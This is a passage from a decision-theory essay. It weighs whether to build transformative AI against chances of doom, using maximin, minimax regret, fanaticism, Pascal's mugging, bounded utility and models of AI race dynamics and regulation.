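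The strong version could rule the gamble out, but Buchak lists three common criticisms: it lacks a good justification, is vague, and ignores the harm that precautions can do. If stopping AI might also cause serious harm, by prolonging disease or leaving humanity exposed to other dangers, the principle seems to forbid stopping as well. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, doubts that any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and instead describes various precautionary practices used in navigation.

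### Using the worst probability

People usually know something about the odds. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) developed a rule for people who have a range of plausible probabilities but can't choose one. Under this rule, they calculate an option's expected utility at every probability in the range and judge the option by the lowest result.

The rule explains the result of an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn for a $100 prize, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because it would have to make both red and black less than 50% likely in the second urn. But if the chance of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour is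 worth only $30 at the worst probability, compared with $50 for the first urn.

Suppose the chance of doom could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. Building AI then has the value

$$\min_{0.03\le p\le 0.99}(1-p)F=0.01F,$$

which is the value of the 99% gamble. On Bostrom's figures that is 14 years, so the rule prefers the status quo. Unlike maximin, however, it responds to evidence. If research showed that the chance of doom was at most 90%, building would be worth at least 140 years and the rule would favour it. The rule expresses ambiguity aversion, which Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes from risk avoidance as a basis for worst-case arguments.

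The rule depends heavily on whose forecasts are included. A single credible forecaster who puts the risk at 99% determines the answer, even if a thousand others put it at 3%. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares judging by the lowest expected utility with a stricter standard, on which one option beats another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range. With a break-even risk of 97%, that standard favors neither building nor refusing, because building is better at 3% and worse at 99%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule still recommends refusing, because it uses the most pessimistic forecast.

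A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives some weight to each end of the range. If the pessimistic end has weight α, the gamble is worth as much as one whose chance of doom is

$$0.99\alpha+0.03(1-\alpha).$$

With equal weights, for example, that comes to 51%. The table gives the weight on 99% at which a person would start to reject the gamble.

| What flourishing offers | Break-even risk | Weight on 99% needed to reject |
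|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97.1% | 98% |
| A future twice as good | 50% | 49% |
| Infinite wealth and half the deaths, γ = 2 | 30% | 28% |
| Infinite wealth only, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 4% |
| Infinite wealth only, γ = 3 | 2.6% | none |

Someone who values years of life equally is justified in refusing only if they are almost totally pessimistic. If someone expects AI to bring only wealth and their γ is 2, a little pessimism is enough. With a γ of 3, they would refuse even if they were sure that the most optimistic figure in the range was right. Arguments about how to handle unknown odds therefore matter most for people whose break-even risk is in the middle of the range. For many others, the value of flourishing largely determines the answer.

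### Minimising regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a different cautious rule. The *regret* of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, given the true state of the world. His rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

On Bostrom's figures, the largest regret from building is 26 years, which occurs if the true risk is 99% and people get 14 expected years instead of 40. The largest regret from refusing is 1,318 years, which occurs if the true risk is 3% and they get 40 years instead of 1,358. Minimax regret therefore favours building, even though the same 99% risk leads Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to favour refusing. If AI brings only infinite wealth and γ is 2, minimax regret favours refusing. The status quo is then worth 325 in Jones's model and flourishing 350, so at the same two risks the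 largest regret is about 322 from building and about 15 from refusing.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that when a policymaker must either act or not, the minimax-regret choice is to act if the highest and lowest possible effects add up to more than zero. For the AI gamble, this means building if the break-even risk is above 51%, the midpoint between 3% and 99%. Randomising can make the largest regret slightly lower, and on Bostrom's figures the best policy is to build with a probability of about 98%. A hospital can apply this kind of result by treating only some patients, but humanity can't expose only part of itself to extinction.

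In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) classes minimax regret, along with maximin and the Hurwicz rule, as conservative. The AI example shows that a conservative rule does not always recommend against a dangerous technology. Minimax regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so large enough possible benefits can outweigh even a credible forecast of near-certain doom.

Judging by the worst case leads to different advice once waiting is possible. Suppose, as in Bostrom's worked example, that safety research lowers the chance of doom by 10% a year, but nobody knows whether that chance starts at 3%, 99% or somewhere in between. The table compares plans that people must choose in advance.

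| Plan | Expected years if risk starts at 3% | Expected years if risk starts at 99% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,358 | 14 | 766 |
| Wait 6.5 years | 1,178 | 602 | 180 |
| Wait 15.9 years | 950 | 780 | 408 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 | 1,318 |

Minimax regret recommends waiting about six and a half years. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule recommends waiting 15.9 years, because it uses only the 99% column. Both rules favour a delay, although they gave different answers when the choice was between building and never building.

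There is no accepted way to choose between them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that almost everyone agrees on rejecting a *dominated* option, one that another option matches or beats in every possible state of the world. The rules for choosing among the remaining options are only more or less reasonable, and none is best in every state. In this example, never building is dominated, since waiting 6.5 years gives a longer life expectancy whatever the starting risk. It would not be dominated if safety research might achieve nothing, because never building would be the best plan if the risk stayed at 99%.

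### Robust rules for AI policy

Planners for climate change and natural disasters often use *robust decision making*, which tests policies against many plausible futures instead of one forecast. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that such methods are largely untested for frontier AI. It also calls cost–benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions with this much uncertainty. A few economic models from 2026 apply worst-case reasoning to AI policy, though mostly to unknowns other than the chance of doom.

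*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know what an AI company has learned privately, or how much more the company cares about its own gains than about harm to others. The paper shows that the best worst-case guarantee comes from a cap on how fast the company can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as public evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it were expanding the technology itself. The company is always more willing to take risks than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it has a reason that society would share. The cap can therefore never do worse than the regulator's own plan. But the regulator still starts with a definite probability that the technology is dangerous, so the cap solves the problem of an untrustworthy company but not the problem of unknown odds.

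*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit delay to 12 months, without knowing how productive safety research will be. In its scenario, safety research must cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57. At the assumed productivity, that would take at least 17.2 months, even with all of a lab's computing power. Development can last at most 30 months, so the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. A worst-case guarantee therefore requires some confidence that productivity won't fall below that level. If productivity is slightly above this minimum, a lab can meet both limits by doing safety research first and then resuming development. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

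Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret. A regulator must fix the shares of computing power that a lab spends on safety, on more capable models and on customers before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with a fully informed regulator's choice. In the ten descriptions where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points under the paper's main budget. It can reach 5.9 points when safety research does make AI more capable and customers can use all the computing power freed at the end of development.

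These regrets are small partly because even an informed regulator with the same budget and fixed shares could do little better. In Gan's main scenario, the best such plan lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 58%. Gan notes that a plan can be robust within the set considered and still leave the risk high.

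## Can a tiny chance of a vast outcome settle the question?

Maximin judges an option only by its worst possible outcome. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, expected utility can let the best possible outcome determine the choice, however unlikely it is. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that, for any certain good, a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better.

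A fanatic would take the 99% gamble for a good enough future, and would prioritize a tiny reduction in extinction risk over almost any other good cause. The two main ways to avoid fanaticism also have strange consequences. Concern about AI mostly doesn't depend on fanaticism, because few estimates of the probability of doom are tiny, although one person's chance of preventing doom may be.

### An unlimited prize

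Under expected utility, flourishing has to be more than 100 times as good as the status quo to justify a 99% chance of doom, and more than a million times as good to justify a 99.9999% chance. If utility has no upper limit, a good enough outcome justifies any risk short of certain doom, as infinite wealth did in Jones's model when γ was 1 or less.

On the impersonal view, gains of this size are easy to find, since a billion-year future is a million times as long as a 1,000-year one. Giving bad outcomes extra weight only increases the gain needed to justify the risk. Someone who squares the chance of flourishing would still accept a 99.9999% risk of doom if flourishing were more than a trillion times as good as the status quo.

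The same arithmetic makes very small cuts in risk look valuable. Pettigrew's long happy future would contain about 10¹⁷ lives of 100 years each. Wilkinson imagines a $2,000 donation for bednets that is certain to prevent one death from malaria. A donor who gave every future life equal weight, and expected survival to lead to that future, would give the $2,000 to AI safety instead if doing so lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 10¹⁷. Even if the bednets saved a million people, the donor would still choose AI safety if it lowered that chance by more than 1 in 100 billion.

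So people can appeal to a vast future both to justify building AI and to justify stopping it. A fanatic chooses whichever option is more likely to lead to that future. Suppose refusing to build AI now leaves a 5% chance of reaching it later by a safer route. The fanatic then refuses the 99% gamble, which offers only a 1% chance, and accepts the 3% gamble, which offers 97%. Making the future even better changes neither choice, because the break-even risk stays close to 95%.

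### Double or nothing

Suppose humanity could bet its future again and again. Each bet has a 3% chance of doom, and each win doubles the value of the future. The expected value rises by 94% with every bet, so someone who maximises expected value always takes the next one.

| Bets | Chance of surviving them all | Value after surviving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 97% | 2 | 1.94 |
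| 10 | 74% | 1,024 | 755 |
| 100 | 4.8% | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| 500 | 1 in 4 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁴³ |

There is never a good point to stop, so if the offers keep coming, humanity keeps accepting them until it loses, which is certain to happen eventually.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a similar example with better odds. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working, and then keeps offering ten times as many years for another 0.1% cut in the chance. Each swap looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

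Nobody can make up for losing a bet on extinction by playing again, so such bets fall outside a defence people often give of expected value, that it does best in the long run. That defence relies on the average result of many independent bets tending to approach the expected value. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that it can also fail when the players survive. In the paper's example, Satan visits Earth every 50 years and offers to toss a coin that is extremely unlikely to land heads. Heads brings bliss on a vast number of planets, and tails brings everyone 50 years of excruciating pain. Over a billion years of tosses, the chance of ever getting heads is far smaller than one in a googol. Satan makes the prize big enough that accepting always has the higher expected utility, so maximising expected utility almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture.

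### Pascal's mugging

A single bet can cause trouble. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. It contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay him in happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, and he would give up only one, so he hands over the wallet.

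Bigger promises may be less believable, but their probability need not fall fast enough to offset their size. Yudkowsky, who coined the name, had already made this argument in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a number of simulated people too large to write out in full, even with every atom in the known universe. But a few symbols can define that number. Under a common formal rule, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability falls.

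Readers of the post suggested other reasons not to pay the mugger. One thought the possibilities would cancel out, because he might be just as likely to kill the people if he *were* paid. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and with so many lives at stake, that slight difference is enough to favor paying. A third said that anyone who gave in to such threats could be controlled by whoever named the biggest number. That is a sensible objection, but the harm from being exploited is finite, so a large enough threat would outweigh it too.

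### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Fanaticism might seem to refute any theory that leads to it. But Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*, which is their word for fanatical.
- It is *timid*, meaning that sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it.
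- It is *non-transitive*, meaning that it ranks some option A above B, and B above C, but not A above C.

The proof follows the same steps as the devil's offers, starting with a guaranteed good. Unless the theory is timid, a slightly lower chance of some larger prize is better. That gamble is in turn worse than a slightly lower chance of an even larger prize, and repeating the step makes the chance of winning as small as you like. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original guaranteed good, so the theory is reckless.

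Timidity is harder to accept than it first appears. Suppose a rescue device has a 10% chance of being needed, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers a new version that saves 10,000, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each upgrade saves ten times as many lives when it works, and at most one fewer when it doesn't. After 1,000 upgrades, the device has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can rank this device below the original, but if the theory is transitive, it must then reject at least one of the upgrades.

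Recklessness has equally serious problems. The *St Petersburg gamble* pays 2 units of utility if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A reckless person would therefore swap any winnings for another turn, even though they knew before playing that a second turn would be no better than the first. They would also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, but who spend nearly everything they have looking for it instead of building a utopia.

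### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* grants that first impressions can mislead, but replies that his opposition to fanaticism grows stronger the more he thinks about it.

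One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns scale. Suppose that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 100 lives for certain. Could a chance that small still be better than saving one life for certain, if the prize were large enough?

If no prize is large enough to make a one-in-a-million chance of it better than saving 100 lives, then none is large enough to make that chance better than saving one life. If one were, we could multiply the values on both sides by 100. That shouldn't change which is better, since every life is worth the same. But then a one-in-a-million chance of a prize 100 times as large would be better than saving 100 lives, which contradicts the starting assumption.

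Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is no better than even the most trivial certain good. Then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical chances where even the largest prize at the lower chance is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds this absurd.

His other main argument concerns people who are unsure how much value the rest of the world contains. Suppose a donor prefers saving one life to a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize, but cares about total value, including the value of lives in the ancient Indus Valley, which nobody knows much about. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one more life hardly raises the chance that total value exceeds any given level, and a small chance of an enormous prize raises it more. The risky option can then be at least as likely as the safe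 one to exceed any given level, and more likely to exceed some, which seems to be a conclusive reason to prefer it.

Suppose the donor could do years of research and find out exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. Whatever they learned, they would no longer prefer the risky option, because what happened in the Bronze Age should make no difference to the choice. So they prefer the risky option now, even though they know they would change their mind if they learned more. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. He has since defended a related argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

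But fanatics have much the same problem with the St Petersburg gamble. They know that whatever they win, they will want to swap it, yet they have no reason to swap before playing. Kosonen argues that two of the principles behind the Indus Valley argument also imply that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's case makes fanaticism harder to dismiss as a simple mistake, but it doesn't make the 99% gamble seem wiser.

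### Putting a ceiling on utility

One way to avoid fanaticism is to use a bounded utility function. If flourishing can be at most *B* times as good as the status quo, and doom has a utility of zero, the break-even formula gives

$$p^*=1-\frac{S}{F}\le 1-\frac{1}{B}.$$

With a ceiling of *B* times the status quo, no gamble with a chance of doom above 1 − 1/*B* is worth taking. A ceiling of ten times the status quo rules out risks above 90%, and a ceiling of 100 times rules out risks above 99%. So the ceiling must be fairly low, below 100 times the status quo, to rule out even the 99% gamble.

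A ceiling on utility also limits how many double-or-nothing bets a person would take. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, someone at today's consumption would accept two successive bets that each offered to double their consumption at a 3% risk of death, but would then be too close to the ceiling to accept a third. Kosonen adds that a ceiling has theoretical support, since the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded.

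The drawback of bounded utility is near-indifference between very good outcomes. For example, if a future *x* times as large as the status quo has a utility of 100*x*/(*x* + 99), which can never reach 100, then a future 10,000 times as large has a utility of 99.02, and one a million times as large has 99.99. Someone with this function would refuse a 1% risk of doom to make the first future 100 times larger. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice in which such caution looks silly. One coin toss brings either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery. Another brings either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. If the utility of ten billion happy years is already close enough to the upper limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and the first toss is better.

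A ceiling can also make the choice depend on what happens in other galaxies. With the same function, suppose flourishing is 1,000 times as valuable as the status quo. If humanity is alone in the universe, the break-even risk is 98.9%, so the gamble with a 99% risk of doom is not worth taking. Now suppose that distant civilisations, which we can never affect, already contain a million times as much value as our status quo. Our fate then changes the total only slightly, and over that small range the curve is almost straight. The break-even risk rises to 99.9%, so the same gamble is worth taking. It is hard to see why the welfare of distant strangers should make humanity more willing to risk its own extinction.

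A ceiling on utility faces other objections. Kosonen shows that if value adds up across lives, a ceiling can favour a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is a limit to how bad suffering can get, even if there is a limit to how good happiness can get. They also show that people who apply expected utility to their uncertainty about moral theories may end up reckless anyway. If they give any credence to a theory without a ceiling, its enormous values can dominate the average. Some philosophers avoid this by acting on the single theory they find most plausible.

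### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, so Pascal would not give the mugger his wallet. It is hard to decide how small a probability must be before we can ignore it. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, and reasonable people ignore it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably differ.

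A 1% chance of flourishing is far above all of these thresholds, so none of them affects the 99% gamble. The table gives the highest chance of doom that a good enough future could justify under each approach.

| Approach | Highest acceptable chance of doom |
|---|---|
| No ceiling, nothing ignored | any risk below 100% |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | all but 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 144,768 | 99.9993% |
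| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Ceiling of 100 times the status quo | 99% |
| Ceiling of 10 times the status quo | 90% |

Ignoring small chances does not reliably stop repeated bets either. Someone who planned ahead using Buffon's threshold would see no value in a plan to take more than 302 of the double-or-nothing bets, because the chance of surviving 303 is below 1 in 10,000. But if they survived all 302, the next bet would have a 97% chance of success, so they would have good reason to take it.

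The simplest version of the rule also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 3% chance of doom, spread evenly over the next ten years. The chance of doom on any particular day is less than 1 in 100,000. Someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore doom if they considered each day separately, but not if they considered the decade as a whole. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories that ignore improbable states of the world cannot avoid this dependence.

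Kosonen examines several more careful versions. In *tail discounting*, which Beckstead and Thomas also describe, people rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, they would ignore the best outcomes whose combined chance is less than 1 in 10,000, and do the same for the worst. The ignored outcomes can still break ties. Splitting doom into separate outcomes by date makes no difference, because every date is equally bad and their chances are added together.

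But the threshold makes a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives just below it no better than a chance of saving one life just above it, even if the two chances differ by a trillionth of a percent. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the approach either gives much the same verdicts as fanaticism or gives people cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kosonen finds that people who ignore small probabilities can also be vulnerable to *money pumps*, series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

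### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes dismiss work on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging, and supporters of the work often reply that the chance of doom is not small. The supporters are right about the estimates, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% is well above Buffon's threshold.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, says the reply misses the point. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make it land on heaven in return for your wallet. Paying would be foolish even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Something is a Pascal's mugging because its chance of *making a difference* is tiny, however likely the disaster is.

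On LessWrong, one reader answered that the argument is usually about what governments or society should do. Few people doubt that a government could noticeably affect the risk, so in that context a high chance of doom is a good reply. Thornley accepted this, but said he mostly hears the argument from individuals wondering whether to work on AI safety.

He thinks that individuals also have a good enough chance, because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because many people are that close to a president and very few of them have ever changed a president's mind.

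A better reply is that small contributions add up. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that if enough people can each lower the risk by a tiny amount, they would all want everyone to do it, and it would be silly for each of them to refuse just because their own part is so small. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a similar argument from Kosonen about an asteroid. If many defences together would almost certainly stop it, the fact that each one probably won't matter is no reason to launch none of them.

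People act on very small chances in ordinary life. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of airline pilots, who train for engine failures that cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. But the training is a small sacrifice compared with a whole career or a large share of someone's income. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit.

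Kosonen's rough, conservative estimate is that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If every dollar helped equally, a $2,000 donation would lower it by 1 in 50 billion, a chance that Buffon and Condorcet would ignore but Monton would not. With 8.3 billion people alive, that saves about a sixth of a life in expectation, compared with one life from Wilkinson's bednets. Counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live later raises the figure to two million lives. On this estimate, a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets is relying on a tiny chance of affecting a vast future. If the money were more than about six times as effective, AI safety would save more lives in expectation than bednets even counting only people alive today.

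The calculation assumes that the money does no harm. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion of Thornley's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it. The reader thought that most people in the field believe some respected projects make doom more likely, but disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that both chances count. A larger future multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit, so it doesn't help a donor tell which is more likely.

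## How do the views judge a fall in the chance of doom from 99% to 3%?

If safety research cut the chance of doom from 99% to 3%, many people who had opposed building transformative AI would have reason to change their minds. Others would still oppose it. The lower risk has no value to them if they can prevent the AI from being built, but it may have great value if someone else is going to build it anyway.

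The table applies the main views to both gambles. The last two columns give the value of the fall in the chance of doom as a multiple of the status quo's value, so a figure of 1 means the fall is worth as much as the whole future without transformative AI. "Chances squared" means extra weight on bad outcomes, with an exponent of 2.

| View, and what flourishing offers | Break-even risk | 99% gamble | 3% gamble | Value of the fall if others build AI anyway | Value if people can refuse |
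|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, infinite wealth | 100% | accept | accept | undefined | undefined |
| Expected value, a billion years instead of 1,000 | 99.9999% | accept | accept | 960,000 | 960,000 |
| Expected value, 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | refuse | accept | 33.6 | 33.0 |
| The same years, chances squared | 83% | refuse | accept | 32.9 | 31.9 |
| γ = 3, infinite wealth and half the deaths | 27% | refuse | accept | 1.31 | 0.33 |
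| γ = 2, infinite wealth | 7.1% | refuse | accept | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| γ = 2, growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | refuse | accept | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| γ = 3, infinite wealth | 2.6% | refuse | refuse | 0.99 | 0 |
| γ = 2, growth of 10% a year, chances squared | 2.5% | refuse | refuse | 0.99 | 0 |
| Maximin, safe status quo | 0% | refuse | refuse | 0 | 0 |

The rules for unknown odds don't need separate rows. Once everyone agrees on a single probability, minimax regret and judging by the worst plausible probability both give the same answer as expected utility.

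### Three patterns

None of these views supports taking the gamble at a 99% chance of doom but not at 3%, because the prize is the same and is more likely at 3%. Each view therefore supports taking the gamble in both cases, in neither, or only at 3%.

Someone with log utility accepts both gambles if AI brings infinite wealth. A finite gain would have to multiply consumption by about 10²⁵⁸ to justify a 99% chance of doom, assuming AI only made people richer and consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. The result is also sensitive to γ. If γ is 1.01 instead of 1, the break-even risk in Jones's model drops from 100% to 93%, so the planner refuses the 99% gamble.

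Some old or ill people would accept both gambles simply because, as Bostrom points out, they have less to lose from an early launch. On his figures, the 99% gamble is worth 14 years of life to anyone, so a person who cared only about their own years of life would gain from it if they expected to live for less than that.

On half of the views in the table, the gamble is not worth taking at a 99% chance of doom but is worth taking at 3%. Under expected utility, this happens whenever flourishing is between about 1.03 and 100 times as good as the status quo. People who hold these views can still disagree at nearly every probability in between. At a 10% chance of doom, someone who counts years of life would build AI, while someone with a γ of 2 who expects only wealth from it would not.

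A planner with a γ of 3 who expects AI to bring only wealth refuses both gambles, and so does someone like Cara if the status quo is safe. The average person might also refuse both, if Häggström is right that they would reject even a 1% risk for a very long life.

The planner refuses the 3% gamble much less firmly than Cara does. The planner's break-even risk, 2.6%, is so close to 3% that a 0.5% chance of immediate extinction without AI would make the planner accept. Halving the death rate would have a much larger effect.

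### Combining two kinds of caution

A person can be cautious in both Ann's way and Ben's. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and γ is 2, the status quo is worth about 95.1% as much as flourishing. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the 3% gamble, because a 97% chance of flourishing is worth slightly more than that. Someone who also squares the chance of flourishing treats 97% as 94.1%, and refuses the gamble because that is slightly less than 95.1%. Squaring lowers the break-even risk from 4.9% to about 2.5%.

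Changing the verdict takes quite a lot of extra caution. With Ben's exponent of 1.32, the break-even risk is 3.7%, so he would still accept. He would refuse only if his exponent were above about 1.6, or above 2.4 if AI brought infinite wealth. If AI also halved the death rate, even someone who squared the chances would accept a risk of about 16% in return for fast growth.

Adding a risk function can also count the same caution twice. Economists often estimate γ from choices between risky options, and usually attribute all the caution they observe to diminishing value. If some of it comes from giving bad outcomes extra weight, the true γ is lower than their estimate, and someone who adopts a risk function should use a lower γ. With a γ close to 1, squaring the chances lowers the break-even risk for fast growth from 35% to 19%, so the 3% gamble is still clearly worth taking.

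### When refusing makes no difference

On Bostrom's figures, the fall from 99% to 3% is worth 1,344 expected years of life per person if the gamble will go ahead regardless, because it raises the total from 14 to 1,358. If people can refuse the gamble, the fall is worth only 1,318 years, because at 99% they would have refused and kept their 40 years. The difference of 26 years is the value of being able to refuse at 99%.

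Squaring the chances makes little difference. The fall is then worth about 1,317 years if nobody can stop the gamble and 1,277 if people can stop it.

Being able to refuse AI matters much more to someone who expects only wealth from it. With a γ of 2 and infinite wealth, the fall from 99% to 3% is worth slightly more than the entire status quo if others will build AI anyway. If people can refuse, the fall is worth only about 4% of the status quo, because they would have refused the 99% gamble and the 3% gamble is only a little better than having no AI.

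With a γ of 3, cutting the chance of doom from 99% to 3% has no value to people who can refuse the gamble, because they would refuse it at either level of risk. People who can't refuse do benefit, because they go from almost certain death to a 97% chance of a future slightly better than the status quo.

So opposing AI development is consistent with working hard to make it safer. Jones addresses the two questions in separate papers, first what risk society should accept, and later how much to spend on safety "assuming A.I. will be developed". A planner could reject AI in answer to the first question and still spend heavily in answer to the second.

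A fall from 99% to 3% is larger than most safety policies could achieve. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% when safety research comes first, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Catastrophe there means an irreversible loss of human control, which we can treat as doom for comparison.

Someone who counts years of life would accept the gamble at a risk of either 75% or 8%, and would gain 938 expected years from the fall in risk. Someone with a γ of 2 who expects infinite wealth and nothing else would refuse at both risks. The fall would be worth nothing to them if they could refuse the gamble, and about 72% of the value of the status quo if they couldn't. It changes the decision only for people whose break-even risk is between 8% and 75%, such as those who think flourishing would be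 twice as good as the status quo.

### Can anyone refuse?

Most people have no control over the gamble. Häggström, who is 58, writes that the head of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone else on the AI race, and therefore on whether Häggström lives to 65.

Governments and companies have more power, but competition may prevent them from using it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race between two rivals in which a disaster would harm both equally, whoever caused it. If one rival is going to build AI anyway, the other can't avoid the danger by waiting, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. That choice depends only on how much better it is to win than to come second.

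The break-even formula gives the same result. Let *L* be the value of coming second in a race that doesn't end in doom. If the rival is certain to build, waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*L* and building is worth (1 − *p*)*F*. The chance of survival is the same either way, so building is better whenever *F* exceeds *L*, whether the chance of doom is 3% or 99%. Tan calls the conditions under which rivals build despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". A worse disaster enlarges this region because it lowers the value of building without reducing the incentive to build first.

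The case for joining the race depends heavily on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. If joining raised the chance of doom from 3% to 10%, it would be worthwhile only if winning were at least 8% better than coming second. Tan finds that sharing the prize between the rivals, or making whoever builds unsafe AI liable for enough of the harm, could remove the incentive to race.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar trap for companies. When the market is large enough, companies race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value. Limits on resources and ways for companies to commit themselves to caution can sometimes help.

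*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason for hope about refusal. In its model, each country has a threshold of catastrophic risk above which pausing is its best response to its rival. The thresholds can differ, so the leading country may want to pause while the one behind still wants to race.

If the thresholds lie between 3% and 99%, countries would pause at 99% and race at 3%, so the fall in risk could itself determine whether anyone can refuse the gamble. Someone who counts years of life would still gain 1,318 years. But a person with a γ of 3 who expects only wealth would be about 0.4% worse off than under the pause, because they consider the 3% gamble slightly worse than the status quo. Cara would consider the change a disaster, since the worst outcome would go from a safe status quo to extinction. People who would refuse the 3% gamble therefore have a reason to want an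 enforceable agreement in place before AI becomes safe enough that countries would race.

### Does maximin's indifference refute it?

Even if somebody is certain to build AI, maximin gives no reason to prefer a 3% chance of doom to a 99% chance, because doom is the worst outcome in both cases. Comparing the next-worst outcomes doesn't help, because both are flourishing and differ only in probability.

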